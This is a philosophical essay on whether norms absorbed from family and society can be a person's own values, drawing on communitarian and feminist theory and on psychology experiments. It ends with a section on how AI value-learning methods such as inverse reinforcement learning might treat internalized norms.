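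Sandel thinks this view does not fit people's moral experience. People understand themselves as members of a family or a nation, and feel they owe some people more than justice requires, though they never agreed to it. He argues that someone incapable of such attachments would lack character and have little to guide her choices. Sandel concludes that a person discovers her deepest ends by reflecting on who she already is. On his account, Hana, who wants to leave home to become her own person, would be looking for a self without attachments or ends.

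A reviewer in The Mises Review agrees that the idea of an unencumbered self is mistaken but denies that Rawls's theory depends on it. Rawls asks what principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own values or place in society. A juror can set aside her friendships for the length of a trial without believing that she is a person without friends.

Another difficulty is what it means to "call into question" who someone is. If Naomi left her church, she might lose her sense of who she is, which can be terrible. But she would still be the woman who grew up in it, with the same memories and the same brother, and years later she could judge whether she had been right to leave. Sandel's claim is plausible about a person's understanding of herself, but it does not show that no person exists apart from the norm.

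### Taylor on strong evaluation

Taylor better explains how a norm could be part of someone, by suggesting that she sees and judges things through it. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, explains that Taylor starts from Frankfurt's idea that people evaluate their own desires, and distinguishes two ways of doing this. Choosing between vanilla and strawberry ice cream takes only weak evaluation, because a person goes by what she feels like. In strong evaluation, she ranks desires, feelings or whole ways of life as higher or lower, noble or base. Someone on a beach who sees a child drowning thinks that saving the child is worthier than finishing her ice cream. If she stopped caring about drowning children, she could not dismiss this as a change of taste.

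Taylor holds that the standards people use in strong evaluation do not become valid because people want or choose them, and that nobody could be a full human agent without such standards. Ruth's observance of the Sabbath may give her standards of this kind. She did not choose it as she might choose a hobby, and it now helps her tell rest from idleness and a good week from a merely busy one.

Taylor objects on this basis to Sartre's idea of radical choice. If the young man torn between joining the Resistance and staying with his mother created the claims on him by choosing, he could end the dilemma by deciding that his mother had no claim. And if he chose without seeing either course as worthier in any respect, his choice would be like picking an ice cream flavor. Choosing values therefore requires some standards that the person has not chosen. Taylor's argument shows that people cannot choose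 all their standards at once, but it leaves them free to reject any one standard by appealing to others.

### An identity formed in conversation

Taylor, in *The Politics of Recognition*, adds that people form their identities in dialogue. They need language to understand themselves, including the "languages" of gesture, art and love, and they learn it from people who matter to them. He insists that this is "not just a fact about *genesis*", because the dialogue continues throughout life. A woman may still argue with her father in her head thirty years after his funeral. He also argues that people can enjoy some goods only by sharing them. If she can have the Friday evenings she loves only with her family, then her family is part of her identity.

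One could object that adults should try to outgrow this dependence, so that they need other people for happiness but not to define who they are. Taylor replies that this would take enormous effort and probably "many wrenching break-ups". He adds that even a hermit has God to talk to, and a solitary artist works for a future audience. Taylor also traces the ideal of finding one's own original way of being human to the late eighteenth century, and especially to the philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder. So Hana's wish to owe nothing to her upbringing comes partly from her culture.

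But Taylor says that people define themselves "sometimes in struggle against" what others want to see in them. Hana's father may have shaped her identity by teaching her a norm she fought against. That norm would then be a permanent part of how she understands herself, though she has never held it as a value.

### MacIntyre on roles and stories

MacIntyre emphasizes the roles people inherit. In a passage quoted in *Some Problems with Communities of Choice* (Shields, 2005), he writes that everyone is someone's son or daughter, a citizen of some city and a member of some clan or nation. What is good for a person has to be good for someone in those roles, which bring debts and expectations she did not choose.

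In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre argues that people can understand an action only as part of a story. A woman who drives two hundred miles every Sunday may be visiting the father who raised her alone, and her reasons for going make sense only in light of that history. The story began before she was born, and other people have parts in it, so she is at most its co-author. She has to know which stories she belongs to before she can work out what she should do.

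However, MacIntyre calls these inherited roles a "moral starting point" and says that a person need not accept the moral limits of the communities that formed her. She looks for the good by moving on from that starting point. He also describes a living tradition as a long argument about what it stands for. On this view, Clara could not think about motherhood without the examples of her mother and aunt, but she could decide to continue their story differently.

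### Martin on finding out what one wants

MacIntyre's roles come with expectations. Martin (2024), in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women’s Autonomy*, draws on Hegel to explain how a shared norm can enter into desires that are still vague. Martin argues that people find out what they want by expressing it, not by inspecting desires that are already clear, much as a writer finds out what she thinks by trying to put it into words.

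Suppose someone cares vaguely about justice and begins by posting about it online. She comes to find this superficial and joins a local activist group instead. She learns what she cares about by acting, noticing what was wrong with the form her action took, and trying another. But she has to use forms that other people can understand. For example, casual clothes in Silicon Valley could express a rejection of business as usual only because executives elsewhere wore suits.

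The form then changes the desire. A teenager who wants to reject mainstream values may join the subculture that rejects them most visibly. The vague wish becomes a wish to wear black, follow a vegan diet or support an extreme ideology, and the teenager may no longer be able to imagine life outside the group. Martin concludes that social meanings partly make up a person's understanding of herself, although her own history and temperament influence which practices she adopts.

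### Thwarted autonomy

Martin uses the term "thwarted autonomy" for cases in which a woman values independence and pursues it in ways that deepen her subordination. One case is Miriam Weeks, whom a fellow student at Duke University exposed in 2014 as a performer in violent and degrading pornography. Weeks told an interviewer that the work made her feel like a "strong, independent woman" and had given her back her agency. Martin suggests that Weeks lived among norms that treat women as sexual objects and could feel in control of that role by taking it on deliberately.

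The other case comes from the philosopher Susan Bordo's work on anorexia. Bordo found that women with the illness often associated self-control and freedom with the mind and with men, and the female body with endless need. By starving themselves, they tried to prove that they had the qualities their culture denied to women. Yet the illness left them weak and preoccupied, and took time and energy from their other talents. Bordo calls their behaviour an "unconscious, inchoate" protest.

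These women are difficult for other theories to describe. According to Martin, procedural theorists such as Christman and Friedman mostly look for outside pressures, such as punishment or a lack of schooling, and Weeks faced no obvious pressure of this kind. Stoljar and Benson look for a false norm that a woman cannot recognize as false. But the women Bordo describes were rebelling against an idea of femininity, and they were right that their society associated freedom with men. On Martin's account, these women value independence, and their society gave them a bad way to express it.

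Martin also thinks this shows a limit of Westlund's answerability test. When psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a disorder, a gay patient who took his analyst's challenges seriously might have tried to become heterosexual. He could be willing to answer those challenges and still lack the ideas he needed to understand himself.

The distinction between a value and the ways available to express it is useful but hard to apply. If a protest is unconscious, an observer has to infer what the woman is protesting against, and a philosopher who admires autonomy may be too quick to find a desire for it. Martin treats what women say about themselves as an important starting point but not the final word. If a woman dropped the practice once she had another way to be independent, that would be better evidence. Even this test would not work well for anorexia, because an illness can persist when the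 sufferer no longer sees any point in what it makes her do.

### Whether any commitment is beyond revision

Liberals can accept much of this. Will Kymlicka agrees that people find things worthwhile only because their culture gives those things significance. But he argues that people can still choose among the possibilities their culture offers, and that "no end or goal is exempt from possible re-examination". A wife in an oppressive household, for example, must be free to question what her tradition says about being a good wife. Kymlicka does not require her to question everything, or to have chosen all her attachments.

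Communitarians could refute Kymlicka by finding just one commitment that a person cannot revise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests some candidates. A psychoanalyst might say that some people cannot stop loving their mothers, and an anthropologist might say that an Inuit person cannot simply decide to stop being Inuit. Someone who lost such an attachment might become too disoriented to take a stand on much else.

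These examples show that a person may be unable to give up an attachment, but she may still be able to examine it. A man may conclude that his mother was cruel and still love her. Someone can also reject a particular Inuit custom without ceasing to be Inuit, because belonging to a people doesn't require accepting all of its norms. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a person can pass Christman's test with commitments she could never reject. Whether she could give up a norm therefore doesn't settle whether it is her own.

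### Communities of place and communities of choice

Marilyn Friedman accepts that relationships help to make people who they are, but she questions communitarians' usual examples of families, neighbourhoods and nations, which have often oppressed women. *Feminism and modern friendship* (1989) contrasts these communities of place with communities of choice, such as friendships, trade unions and political movements. According to Shields, Friedman thinks the communities a child is born into may explain the identity she first discovers in herself, but an adult can also define herself through groups she has joined. Friends are especially important to people whose relatives cannot tolerate how they live.

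Shields objects that the contrast is incoherent. People choose by standards they got from earlier communities, and the communities they were born into survive only because members actively keep them going. Shields adds that Friedman makes communitarians sound like determinists by leaving out their qualifications, such as MacIntyre's remark that inherited roles are "in part" what gives a person's life its moral particularity.

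Shields is right that nobody chooses a community without already having some values, but Friedman's view does not require that anyone does. The man whose church condemned homosexuality may choose gay friends in another city because they are loyal and kind, qualities his church taught him to admire. Living among them may then convince him that the church was wrong about love. Shields accepts that people's choices can gradually change the ends they started with. Friedman needs no more than this, because her claim is that chosen communities supplement the ones people are born into, and only perhaps displace them.

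Chosen communities can also impose norms, as Martin's example of the subculture shows. They help someone trying to find out what she values mainly by giving her a second set of standards to compare with the first.

### Communities that demean their own members

The strong claim is most troubling when the shared norm is that some members are inferior. Walzer once suggested that a society with the Indian caste system might be just by its own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few readers found this example attractive, and that many Indian thinkers today want to overcome caste. The phrase "own standards" also leaves unclear whose standards within the society are meant.

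Taylor discusses the idea that a society can imprison people in "a false, distorted, and reduced mode of being" by showing them a contemptible picture of themselves. Some feminists have argued that women who absorb such a picture may be unable to use new opportunities even after the barriers are removed. If this can happen, a norm that helped to form a person can also distort her, a possibility that makes no sense under the strong claim.

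A communitarian can explain the distortion without appealing to a self that existed before society, because communities rarely teach only one thing. Tessman (1996), in *Having a People*, accepts that communities make people who they are but rejects the assumption that communities are unified and homogeneous. Suppose Naomi's church teaches that women must be silent in worship and also that God values every soul equally. Naomi can use the second teaching to criticize the first. Both teachings are part of her, and she may decide that one has kept her from living by the other.

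This reply depends on some usable disagreement within the community. O'Connor (2015), in *The Neo-Hegelian Theory of Freedom and the Limits of Emancipation*, argues that some followers of Hegel leave too little room for it. Robert Pippin, for instance, holds that people always reflect as occupants of some role, such as parent or citizen, and that what counts as a good reason depends on what participants in a shared practice accept. This account works when women ask to become judges, since they want an existing institution to include them. It works less well for people who want to abolish an institution, or to change it in ways whose benefits others will understand only afterwards. These people may seem to have no good reasons by the institution's standards. O'Connor prefers Theodor Adorno's idea of autonomy as resistance, though he considers it incomplete.

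According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hegel mocked the honest citizen who passively absorbs the outlook of his society, calling this "the heroism of dumb service". He thought someone who turned against society was closer to autonomy, even if at odds with himself.

The appeal to membership also has practical dangers. Dagger (1999) argues in *The Sandelian Republic and the Encumbered Self* that Sandel threatens liberal principles he implicitly relies on, particularly when he attacks the unencumbered self and appeals to the obligations of membership. Those principles matter most to a woman whose community tells her she is obliged to obey.

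### Part of the self, or only hard to lose

Communitarians have a good answer to the objection that a norm cannot be a person's own because other people taught it to her. But a norm can be part of her without being one of her values. A man who spent twenty years in prison may be unable to understand himself without that history, but he does not value imprisonment. Ruth may be unable to imagine herself without the shame she learned as a girl, though she would be glad to be rid of it.

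Taylor's concept of strong evaluation helps distinguish these cases from Ruth's observance of the Sabbath. Ruth judges her week by the Sabbath and thinks it deserves her loyalty. When she judges her shame by the same standards, she finds nothing in it to respect, though it may be just as old and just as hard to lose.

A demeaning norm can pass this test too. A woman may sincerely believe that serving men is the highest thing a woman can do, and judge herself by that belief. If it conflicts with other things she cares about, such as her daughter's education, she has grounds of her own to question it. If nothing in her outlook conflicts with it, communitarians have no basis for calling it alien to her. They can still say that it is false and that her community wronged her by teaching it. They also have a reason to be careful in trying to change her mind, because much of her life could stop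 making sense to her without the belief.

### What Meredith is trying to express

Meredith has known her partner only a short time, so his taste in women is unlikely to be part of who she is. A belief that a woman should be pleasing to look at is more likely to be, since she may have learned it as early as she learned to talk. Sandel would ask whether she could understand herself without this belief. Even if she couldn't, the wish for surgery would not necessarily be her own, because she might resent the belief.

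Taylor would ask what kind of evaluation she is making. If she simply likes how larger breasts look, her preference is weak and she could change it without feeling she had betrayed anything. If she thinks she would be less of a woman without them, she is judging herself by a standard of worth, and she can ask whether she would apply it to a sister or a friend. MacIntyre would ask what she thinks a good partner owes. Her family and friends have probably given her several answers, including some that don't require surgery.

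On Martin's account, Meredith may not yet know what she wants. Perhaps people have commented on her body since she was twelve, and she wants to decide for once what they see. The wish for control could be her own, even though advertisements and her partner suggested surgery as the means. Usually, if she chose a poor way to express a wish, she could learn from it by trying another, as the woman who posted about justice did. Surgery is much harder to reverse, so Meredith has good reason to try other ways of taking control first.

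If being part of a person were enough to make a norm authentic, Julie's conviction that looks do not determine a woman's worth would be her own, since she could not give it up if she tried. But if Meredith's parents had taught her the opposite just as thoroughly, her belief would be equally authentic by that standard.

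## What psychology shows about internalized norms and the self

Two daughters can learn the same lesson about women's looks equally well, but one may follow it because she would feel ashamed not to, and the other because she believes it. Psychologists have tried to tell such cases apart. They have also tested how people treat a rule when nobody is watching, and whether people at the bottom of a society come to think they belong there. Experiments can check factual claims that several theories of what makes a value someone's own rely on, though they cannot settle which theory is right.

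### Four grades of internalization

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which holds that people everywhere need autonomy, competence and close ties to others. Deci and Ryan (2000) link conditions that frustrate these needs to poorer motivation, performance and well-being. They use "autonomy" to mean acting willingly and fully endorsing what one does. This sense of the word is closer to Frankfurt's idea of identification than to independence from other people.

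The theory grades internalization by a person's reasons for doing something. In *Culture, Personal Autonomy and Individualism*, Chirkov (2008) explains that researchers name a behaviour, ask "Why do you, or why would you" do it, and have the person rate several possible answers. Each answer represents a grade of internalization, and each grade roughly resembles a condition philosophers have discussed.

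| Grade | Why the person does it | Nearest idea in philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| External | To get a reward or avoid punishment | Bicchieri's obedience from fear, which is not yet internalization |
| Introjected | To win approval, feel proud or avoid guilt | Frankfurt's unwilling addict, if she would rather be rid of the guilt |
| Identified | Because it is important to her | Watson's valuing, as opposed to merely desiring |
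| Integrated | Because she has thought it through and fully chosen it | Valdman's deliberation and Friedman's integration |

The resemblance is weakest for introjection. The Deferential Wife's pride in serving her husband might count as an introjected reason, but her deference passes Frankfurt's test. The integrated grade records only what a person now thinks of her reasons, so the brainwashed Beth would score as high as Ann.

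Researchers usually combine the ratings into one index. A common formula doubles the integrated score, adds the identified score, and subtracts the introjected score and twice the external score. Suppose Ruth rates all four reasons 5 out of 5, because she believes in the Sabbath and also dreads her parents' disappointment. Her index is 10 + 5 − 5 − 10, or zero. A woman who rates every reason 1 also gets zero. The index shows whether endorsement outweighs pressure, but it can hide a strong conviction held alongside strong pressure, a combination often found in convictions from childhood.

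### Internalization and well-being in four countries

Some cross-cultural psychologists regard autonomy as a Western value and expect people elsewhere to benefit less from it. Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues (2003), in *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence*, tested this with 559 students: 195 from the United States, 159 from Russia, 111 from South Korea and 94 from Turkey. The students rated their reasons for following individualistic cultural practices, such as cultivating an identity independent of others, and collectivistic ones, such as sacrificing self-interest for the group. The researchers also distinguished "horizontal" practices, which treat people as equals, from "vertical" ones, which involve rank or competition.

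In all four countries, male and female students with more autonomous reasons tended to report greater well-being. This supports Chirkov's claim that autonomy differs from individualism. A student can put her family first because she believes she should, and another can develop an independent identity because her friends would otherwise think her dull. Dworkin made a similar point about a nun who autonomously vows obedience.

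The students had also internalized horizontal practices more fully than vertical ones. Chirkov and colleagues link this difference to how well each kind of practice fits basic psychological needs. If they are right, people may find it harder to make norms of subordination their own than norms of equality. But university students are seldom at the bottom of a hierarchy, and they rated general practices rather than specific rules, such as a rule that wives must obey their husbands.

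The link between autonomous reasons and well-being doesn't show that autonomous reasons make people happier, since happy people may find it easier to see their duties as chosen. Well-being also isn't a sign that a value is a person's own, since someone may be miserable because of a value that is fully hers, as a pacifist may be during a popular war.

Later research supports the broader theory more than it supports any claim about absorbed norms. Ryan, Duineveld and Di Domenico (2023) reviewed meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and concluded that they support the theory's classification of motives. Vite, Patall and Chen (2024) pooled studies of young people and found that satisfying the need for autonomy correlated with well-being more strongly in collectivistic countries than in individualistic ones. This is the opposite of what one would expect if autonomy mattered only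 in the West. However, the correlation between satisfying that need and ill-being was stronger in the United States and Canada than in East Asia and Europe.

*Cultural Similarities and Differences in the Association of Parental Autonomy Support* (2026), a meta-analysis of 404 studies from 53 countries, found that, on average, the more parents supported their children's autonomy, the fewer emotional and behavioural problems the children had. This is relevant to Naomi's strict but affectionate home, where her parents answered her questions patiently but allowed only one source of answers. A correlation can't show how much each of these habits matters, and parents may also find it easier to give freedom to easy-going children. Even if such support protects children's mental health, a child could still grow up with a value she has never examined.

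### Following a rule when nobody is watching

Self-determination researchers rely on what people say about their reasons. Another approach is to remove the usual reasons for following a rule and count how many people still follow it. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo did this in *Why people follow rules* (2025), in four sets of experiments with 14,034 participants, nearly all online.

In the basic task, a participant moves a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. She starts with one dollar, divided into 20 units, and loses a unit every second. She is told that the rule is to wait for the green light, and that she will earn the most by moving as fast as possible. The light takes twelve seconds to turn green. She is anonymous and alone, and jumping the light carries no penalty and harms nobody.

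Seventy per cent of participants waited. When the researchers first asked participants questions about what waiting would cost, 58 per cent waited. To test whether people were only acting out of habit at a red light, the researchers also replaced the traffic light with a grey area where the rule was to wait until a cross disappeared. About 60 per cent still waited.

A person who is alone may still care what others would do or think, so the researchers asked a separate group to choose under different assumptions about other people. If at most a fifth of the others followed the rule, 28.5 per cent of participants chose to follow it, compared with 56 per cent if more than four-fifths did. Disapproval had a similar effect. Combining these results with a later replication, Gächter and colleagues estimate that about 23 per cent of people follow the rule regardless of what others do or think, and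 about 30 per cent follow it only if enough others do or approve.

Bicchieri distinguishes similar groups, people with a conviction and people who follow a social norm. Seeing others break the rule also reduced compliance. After watching six earlier players all jump the light, 55 per cent of participants waited, compared with 77 per cent of those who repeated the task without seeing anyone. In another experiment, jumping the light cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, which raised compliance from 55 to 61 per cent. Adding a 10 per cent risk of losing all their earnings made almost no difference, while a 90 per cent risk raised compliance to 78 per cent.

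The experiments are good evidence that many people follow rules without supervision, and that some do so without relying on others' example or approval. They provide less evidence about how a particular norm becomes internalized, because participants had learned this rule only minutes before and brought with them only a general readiness to follow rules. An experimenter had also announced the rule, whereas social norms usually develop without an announcement. Nearly all the participants were American online workers, though other researchers using a different task found average compliance of 56 per cent across five countries.

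Whether this readiness is a person's own value remains open. People who were prone to shame were somewhat more likely to wait at the pictured traffic light, so part of the behaviour may be introjected. Compliance was also lower among participants who had answered the questions about cost. Perhaps some people stop following a pointless rule once they think about it, but the questions may instead have corrected misunderstandings. To apply Frankfurt's test, we would have to ask the people who waited whether they wanted to be moved by a rule like this one. Some might say yes, because they value keeping rules even when it costs them something. Others might be embarrassed that they gave up half a dollar to follow it.

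### Whether disadvantaged people believe they deserve less

System justification theory, which the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994, is about whether people believe their society is just, which is a separate question from whether they follow its rules. According to *Trust as a mechanism of system justification*, the theory holds that people are motivated to think well of the social, economic and political systems they depend on, even when those systems put them at a disadvantage. *Do Members of Disadvantaged Groups Explain Group Status With Group Stereotypes?* describes the further prediction that people will attribute a group's low status to its members' lack of ability or effort, even if they belong to the group themselves. If this is right, something like false consciousness is an ordinary result of wanting to live in a fair world.

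Experiments on "depressed entitlement" provided early support. In a 1997 study by Jost, women at Yale thought they deserved less pay for a short writing task than men did, although independent judges found no difference in the quality of the work. This suggests that inequality can affect what people feel entitled to, as Sen thought it did in poor households. But a woman could ask for less because she underrates her own writing, or because she knows what women usually earn. In either case, she need not believe that women deserve less than men, let alone value a world in which they get less.

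The theory's most disputed prediction is the status-legitimacy hypothesis, which holds that, at least in some conditions, people of low status see the system as more legitimate than people of high status do. The reasoning is that a person at the bottom finds it hard to think well of both herself and the system, and may reduce the tension by defending the system more strongly. *The New State That We Are Building* notes that critics treat this prediction as the theory's "litmus test". People's interests and group loyalties could not easily explain such a pattern, so finding it would be evidence of a separate motive to justify the system.

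Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*, tested the hypothesis that people of lower status see the social system as more legitimate than people of higher status do. The study covered 12,788 people in 30 countries. Participants placed themselves on a ten-rung ladder of money, education and respected jobs. They also said how fair they found their society, how far they trusted its government and institutions, and whether differences in power and status were legitimate. People on the top rung rated the system about 15 per cent more legitimate than people on the bottom rung, the reverse of the prediction. None of the eight conditions the researchers tested, including low self-esteem, weak identification with one's class and high national inequality, produced the predicted pattern.

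Most of the samples were university students, so the study included few truly poor people. *The Role of Income in System Justification* adds that people often misjudge their position, tending to place themselves near the middle, although it agrees that studies of perceived status have not confirmed the hypothesis. Results from other measures and groups are more mixed. *Social position and economic system justification in Canada* suggests that hardship generally makes people doubt the system, except when they would lose too much by challenging it. If so, a woman who depends on her husband for food and shelter may have more reason to believe in his authority than a woman with a salary.

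People can also support a system because they expect to benefit from it. Brandt and colleagues describe work by Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears, who argue that members of a low-status group may see the system as legitimate if they think it will allow their group to rise in the long run. Someone who thinks this way may be wrong about her group's prospects, but she hasn't accepted that her group is inferior.

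This evidence supports Dular and Ward's suspicion that privileged people are more likely than oppressed people to accept the beliefs that justify oppression. It doesn't refute Stoljar or Cudd, because their arguments require only that some women have absorbed such beliefs.

### Approval and the true self

Philosophers often rely on intuitions about cases to judge whether a belief or desire is a woman's own, but experiments on the "true self" suggest a reason to distrust those intuitions. In 2014, the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Joshua Knobe reported that people are more likely to see a change in someone as an expression of that person's true self if they think the change is for the better.

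In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two of these experiments with 803 Americans. Participants imagined a person very different from themselves whose behavior had changed. They then chose whether the change came from the person's true self (defined as the deepest and most essential aspect of his being), his "surface self" (what he had learned from society or others), or neither.

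Participants attributed 68 per cent of the good changes to the true self, but only 54 per cent of the bad ones. The difference was larger for alcoholism, where 267 participants chose the true self and 133 the surface self when the change was for the better, compared with 139 and 238 when it was for the worse. The pattern reversed in a story about a boss. Approval of a change therefore influences whether people attribute it to the true self, but does not fully determine it.

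The second experiment used changes on which liberals and conservatives disagree, such as an atheist becoming religious or a sexist becoming egalitarian. Participants rated, on a nine-point scale, the idea that each change revealed the person's true self. Liberals gave an average rating of 6.1 for liberal changes and 4.9 for conservative ones, while conservatives gave 5.6 for liberal changes and 6.6 for conservative ones. The effect was much larger than in the original study. Participants were also slightly more likely to see a change as coming from the true self if they thought it agreed with social norms. So people do not consistently treat the true self as the part of a person that society has not influenced.

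In another of the 2014 experiments, Newman, Bloom and Knobe described a man who is attracted to men but believes that homosexuality is wrong. Liberals were more likely to see the attraction as his true self, and conservatives were more likely to see the belief that way. Friedman's objection to Frankfurt depends on cases like this, in which a person's principles condemn a persistent desire. A reader who sides with the desire may be responding to Friedman's argument, or may just think that the principle is bad.

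Frankfurt's own examples face the same problem. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, discusses Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self, and Frankfurt would attribute this to her second-order desire to be rid of it. Knobe compares Sandra with a reversed version of the case and argues that the second-order desire is not what matters. People may instead see the part of her that wants something good as her true self.

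The bias also affects judgements about values. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, argue that beliefs about a good true self help explain why moral approval influences people's judgements about what someone values, whether she is happy, and whether she is weak-willed. This is a serious problem for anyone who rejects a theory because it conflicts with their intuition about a case. Stoljar's feminist intuition is that preferences shaped by oppressive norms of femininity are not autonomous. She and most of her readers condemn those norms, and their condemnation could produce the intuition even if the women's preferences were entirely their own.

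A defender of a substantive theory could reply that approval of a person's values should count when we judge whether they are her own. If Wolf is right that sanity includes the ability to recognize what is good, we should expect to judge a person's agency partly by her values. But this reply needs an argument that goodness matters to ownership. The intuition alone isn't enough, because conservatives have equally strong intuitions that point the other way. The experiments are also limited to brief descriptions of strangers, and participants judged what came from someone's "true self", which is not quite the same as judging whether she governs herself or whether a value is hers.

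Some philosophical cases are much less exposed to the bias because they hold the value constant. Ann and Beth are equally devoted to work, so disapproval of hard work can't explain why we doubt only Beth's devotion. The same is true of the two girls who, for different reasons, give up music for philosophy. Cases like these are better evidence that history matters than a single story about a woman with a belief we dislike.

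Julie and Meredith differ in what they decide, so they are not matched in this way. We could make a better comparison by changing what Meredith's partner asks for. Suppose he says that he would find her more attractive if she were better read, and after thinking it over she enrols in an evening class on the Russian novel. Like her wish for surgery, her wish to study would come from a remark by an older man she wants to please. If we doubt that the wish for surgery is her own but don't doubt that the wish to study is, the origin of the wish can't be our reason.

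## What the tests imply for AI systems that learn human values

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people value from their choices, statements or feedback. Absorbed norms create a practical problem for its developers, because a choice shows what a person does under the norms she lives with, but not whether she would accept those norms as her own. A system that has only a record of Meredith's choices can't ask her whether her wish is her own, as a person who doubted it could.

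### What a record of choices leaves open

One standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, starts from a record of what someone did in each situation and searches for goals that would explain those actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed, because many different settings of the model produce the same behaviour. Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that favouring simpler explanations cannot even rule out the hypothesis that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible.

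Consider an invented example. Elena wears make-up on 90 of 100 working days and on 20 of 100 days at home. Suppose that each time she wears it, one of three motives decides the matter. She may like how it looks (taste), believe that a woman ought to look groomed (an internalized norm), or expect people at work to treat her worse without it (fear of sanction). Nobody at home would penalize her, so fear plays no part there. All four of these mixtures fit the counts:

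| Mixture | Working days: taste, norm, fear | Days at home: taste, norm | Working days if nobody at work cared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some taste, much fear | 20, 0, 70 | 20, 0 | 20 |
| Some taste, strong norm about work | 20, 70, 0 | 20, 0 | 90 |
| Weak norm about women everywhere, much fear | 0, 20, 70 | 0, 20 | 20 |
| Taste, mainly for dressing up in company | 90, 0, 0 | 20, 0 | 90 |

More observations of the same kind of day would not help, because every mixture predicts the same totals. Observing Elena after her colleagues stopped caring whether she wore make-up would show how much fear had contributed. But it would not distinguish a norm about work from a taste for dressing up around other people, because either would still lead her to wear make-up on 90 days.

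A common formula in value learning, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. With the formula's rationality parameter set to 1, the utility of make-up relative to a bare face is ln(90/10), or about 2.2, at work and ln(20/80), or about −1.4, at home. A system using this formula would infer that Elena prefers make-up at work and a bare face at home. The difference of 3.6 between the two settings could come from taste, conviction or fear.

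*Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues, 2020) studied this ambiguity with simulated players of the ultimatum game, in which a proposer demands part of a sum of money and both players get nothing if the other player rejects the split. Each proposer demands a weighted average of what her own values favour and what she takes the norm to be. For example, a proposer who demands 600 out of 1,000 when the norm is 500 might give half the weight to values that favour 700, or a quarter of the weight to values that favour 900. If the norm rose to 540, she would demand 620 in the first case and 630 in the second. The researchers found that a learner could become more confident in its estimates by playing further rounds with the proposer or by asking "what if" questions, and that the questions required fewer interactions.

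This method can separate a person's values from a norm she follows because others expect it. But if Elena has fully internalized the norm about grooming, the method would count it as one of her values without testing whether it is her own.

### The evidence each test requires

A learner could treat the norm-driven part of Elena's behaviour in three ways. It could keep the norm, counting it as one of her goals and acting on it in new situations. It could weaken the norm, treating it as doubtful and checking with her before relying on it. Or it could set the norm aside, using it to predict what she will do but not counting it among her goals. The learner should instead record the fear-driven part as a penalty she wants to avoid, and should not infer from it that she values make-up.

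| What the test looks to | Further evidence the learner needs | Treatment of the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Whether Elena wants this belief to move her and is content that it does | Keep it if so; set it aside if she wants to be rid of it |
| History | Her reaction, after time to reflect, to an accurate account of how she came to hold it | Keep it if she does not repudiate it; set it aside if she does; weaken it if something may have distorted her reflection |
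| Skills of reflection | Signs that she notices mixed feelings, imagines alternatives and can resist pressure | Keep it if she has used these skills on the norm and still holds it; otherwise weaken it |
| Answerability | Whether she takes objections seriously and answers with reasons of her own | Keep it if so; weaken it if she can only repeat someone else's reasons |
| Content | A judgment about whether the norm is false or oppressive, and whether she can see that | Set it aside if it is and she cannot; otherwise keep it |

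Suppose the strong norm about work explains the counts, and Elena takes a job in which nobody sees her. Her belief is about work itself, so an assistant that keeps the norm would allow time for make-up on 90 of her next 100 working mornings. An assistant that sets the norm aside would allow time on 20. If the assistant thinks the two treatments are equally likely to be right, it should ask Elena, because the average of 55 mornings would be wrong in either case.

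An AI system learning someone's values shouldn't rely only on reports of endorsement, even though they are the easiest evidence to collect, because Friedman's homemaker would also report that she approves of her role. The system should also look for signs of discontent, such as relief on days when Elena doesn't have to dress up. If it works through text and looks for evidence of skill or answerability, it could mistake fluency for reflection and discount the values of people who have thought carefully but write badly.

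More data about Elena is not enough to apply the content test. She may think that customers trust well-groomed staff, or that a woman without make-up is worth less. The learner can find out which she believes, but someone still has to judge whether that belief is false or demeaning.

### The case against preferences as the target

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions or values. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats people's preferences as evidence for alignment but rejects them as its final standard, partly because people may have adapted their preferences to oppressive conditions.

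Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the most detailed case against what they call the preferentist approach. This approach assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that rational people maximize the satisfaction of their preferences, and that AI should satisfy the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. Other people's norms influence preferences, whether someone follows a norm for convenience or from conviction, but preferentist methods usually treat preferences as fixed and independent of other people. An AI system could model both kinds of influence and still be unable to determine whether either is appropriate.

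One possible fix is for the AI system to satisfy the preferences a person would have if she were better informed and had reflected more. This helps if Elena mistakenly thinks her employer requires make-up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it doesn't help when a person's preferences have adapted to an oppressive environment, because her new preferences need not be better informed than her old ones.

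Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected would negotiate. A good assistant would remain uncertain about what its user values, avoid assuming that her preferences in one setting carry over to another, and leave hard choices to her. An assistant for Elena would not infer from her office habits that she wants to wear make-up on a Saturday. This is useful advice, but they also want the assistant to respect her values and let them change in acceptable ways, so someone must still decide which values are hers and which influences on them are acceptable.

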